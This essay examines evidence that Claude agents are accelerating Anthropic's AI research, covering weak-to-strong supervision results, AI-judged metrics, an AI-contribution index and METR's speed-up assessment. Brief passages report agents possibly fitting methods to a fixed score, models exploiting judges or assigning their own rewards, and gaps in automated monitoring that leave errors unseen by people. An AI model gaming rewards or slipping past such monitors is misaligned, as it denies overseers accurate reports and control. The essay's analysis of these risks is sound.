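Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the more open-ended problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters because a model that helps train its successor may have to grade answers from a system more capable than itself. In Song and colleagues' experiments, a fixed judge became less useful as the model writing the answers improved, which shows why such grading is hard.

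The project scored each method by how much of a performance gap it closed:

share closed = (method − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 75% closes three-quarters of the gap.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes nine AI agents that worked in parallel and shared their findings on a common forum. The agents closed 97% of the gap, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers closed about 23% in roughly a week. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

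The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. They may have found methods that suited this test, which is more likely when agents can try many ideas against a fixed score. The agents also had much more time than the people, since two people working 40 hours each would have spent 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. The project is therefore good evidence that agents can search for solutions once someone has defined success, but it doesn't show that they are generally better at research than people.

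An outside test was less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but those papers' authors rejected both results. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may prefer their own approach. But these judges were human experts on the questions, whereas models supplied many of the laboratories' own ratings.

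### Choosing the next step

Anthropic says that Claude's largest remaining weakness is judgment about which goals to pursue. To measure a small part of this, it looked at real sessions in which researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. The test worked as follows:

1. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track.
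2. It showed various Claude models only the work from before the detour and asked what they would do next.
3. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Both models were tested on the same 129 moments. The 95% interval for the 13-point improvement runs from about 1 to 25 points if we treat the two results as independent, but a paired comparison could be more precise.

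Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice could have been better, so these figures don't show that Mythos Preview has better research judgment than Anthropic's staff. On 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the judge prefers Mythos Preview's suggestion in 64% of cases where the researcher's choice was weak and 20% where it was strong, it would prefer the model's suggestion half the time overall only if about 68% of researchers' choices were weak. Neither set was a random sample of researchers' decisions, so we don't know the real share.

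The second set tested the judge for bias, and it shows that the judge doesn't simply prefer whatever a model suggests. A smaller bias is still possible. For example, a fair judge might have preferred the models' suggestions only 10% of the time. The judge might also favour suggestions that resemble its own, so newer models could score better partly because their reasoning or writing is more like the judge's. Researchers could help settle this by grading a sample without knowing who made each suggestion.

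### An index that Claude rates

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (work done by AI without people). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3 Claude "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

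Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Even when Claude leads, a person can still choose the task and decide what to do with the result. The rating describes how much of a task Claude does, so it doesn't measure whether the work was good or improved the next model.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how Anthropic did these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude assigned the levels of AI contribution.

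Even a small error rate in the rater could noticeably change the index. If Claude really leads 20% of the work and the rater gets 10% of cases wrong in each direction, it would correctly count 18 points of that 20% and wrongly add 8 points from the rest, giving 26%. At that error rate, though, the index would have been at least 10% in February, and it was actually below 1%. A constant error rate of this size therefore can't explain the rise. The rater could still be making more mistakes now if more tasks lie close to the line between "collaborates" and "leads".

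Judgments by Claude or another AI enter some of the laboratories' figures but not others:

| Figure | What decides the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude writes over 80% of merged code | Records of who wrote each line | Measures quantity |
| Training code runs 52 times as fast | A clock and correctness checks | Depends on the starting code |
| Agents close 97% of the supervision gap | A scoring rubric that people wrote | Poor transfer to production-scale models |
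| Claude succeeds in 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions | A Claude judge | Counts unnoticed errors as successes |
| OpenAI's agents succeed more often | An AI classifier | Leaves out unclear outcomes |
| Claude picks the better next step 64% of the time | A Claude judge that knows how the session ended | May prefer suggestions like its own |
| Claude leads 26% of research work | A Claude rater | May misjudge borderline tasks |

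A judge model from another developer might share fewer of the model's errors, as Zenil and colleagues' results suggest, but people would still need to check a sample of its ratings. If a laboratory used these ratings to train or select models, the models could also learn to exploit the judge, as some did when they assigned their own rewards.

Automated judgments also determine how much of the agents' work people see. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked every action and blocked about 1 in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that review passed about 50 of them to people. If the automated systems tend to miss a certain kind of error, people have little chance of discovering it through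 this process.

### Whether development has sped up

People can misjudge their own productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI model. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the models are very unlikely to be as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey, and criticized the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up greatly before it was fully automated.

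METR staff then worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to investigate the speed-up, interviewing employees and examining internal data, including results from unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

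The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a report from a little-known site, gives results from 1.1 to 2.9 for other ways of analyzing the data, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The speedup itself therefore seems more certain than its size.

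METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive.

METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, though it has little confidence in the exact number. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Employees told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and that its fully autonomous contributions are still less important. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because respondents had put little effort into their answers.

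Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this drawback in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others move faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR found Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

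Earlier evidence had pointed to a smaller change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling and estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The later card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher than Haiku's because METR included newer, unreleased models, so the three figures should not be read as steps in an acceleration.

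In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam doubted that progress was accelerating in this way and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. METR's assessment weakens the case against any acceleration, at least at Anthropic. It doesn't refute Naam's point about research tasks, because the index measures well-specified tasks and OpenAI is a different company.

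Progress can also speed up without compounding. Suppose a score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19. If it continues to rise by 19 points a year, the speed-up happened once and the yearly gain ratio from then on is 1. The yearly pace could double if Anthropic finished models twice as often, even if each model improved on its predecessor by no more than before.

Whether the process can sustain itself depends on how much each model speeds up research and how much harder the next improvement is. If a new model makes research 20% faster but the next improvement takes 30% more work, that improvement will take 1.3/1.2, or about 1.08, times as long. Progress will slow unless the laboratory adds people or computing power. If the two percentages are reversed, the next improvement will take about 0.92 times as long. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining.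 METR's result is compatible with that estimate. METR ruled out only an acceleration in the growth of training compute as the cause, so steady growth could still be supporting much of the progress.

METR saw no evidence of obstacles that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

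### The missing test of self-judgment

No laboratory has published evidence that better metacognition in one model improved its successor. AI could have produced the speed-up at Anthropic by writing code and running experiments faster, with people and tests catching the mistakes. The improvement in the next-step test is closer to an improvement in self-judgment, since choosing what to do next partly depends on noticing that the current approach isn't working. But the models in that test judged a researcher's session, not their own work, and Anthropic did not connect their scores to the quality of any later model.

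A model's judgments could affect its successor most directly through data preparation, but we can learn little about that work from the laboratories' progress figures. In the closest published case, Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on advice Claude had revised with the help of its constitution improved the model's conduct, but they did not test whether the model also became better at judging itself.

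*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds that the strongest demonstrated improvements relied on the most dependable checks. It ranks formal verifiers as the most dependable and a model's self-assessment as the least. Self-assessment is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the laboratories' gains, but the survey can't rule this out, because outsiders know only what laboratories choose to publish.

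A laboratory could test whether self-judgment helps agents build better models by comparing two groups with the same underlying model, research task and computing budget. Both groups would use their confidence scores to decide which results to trust and which experiments to repeat, but the experimenters would shuffle one group's scores. If the group with unshuffled scores repeatedly produced models that did better on tests neither group had seen, self-judgment would have contributed.
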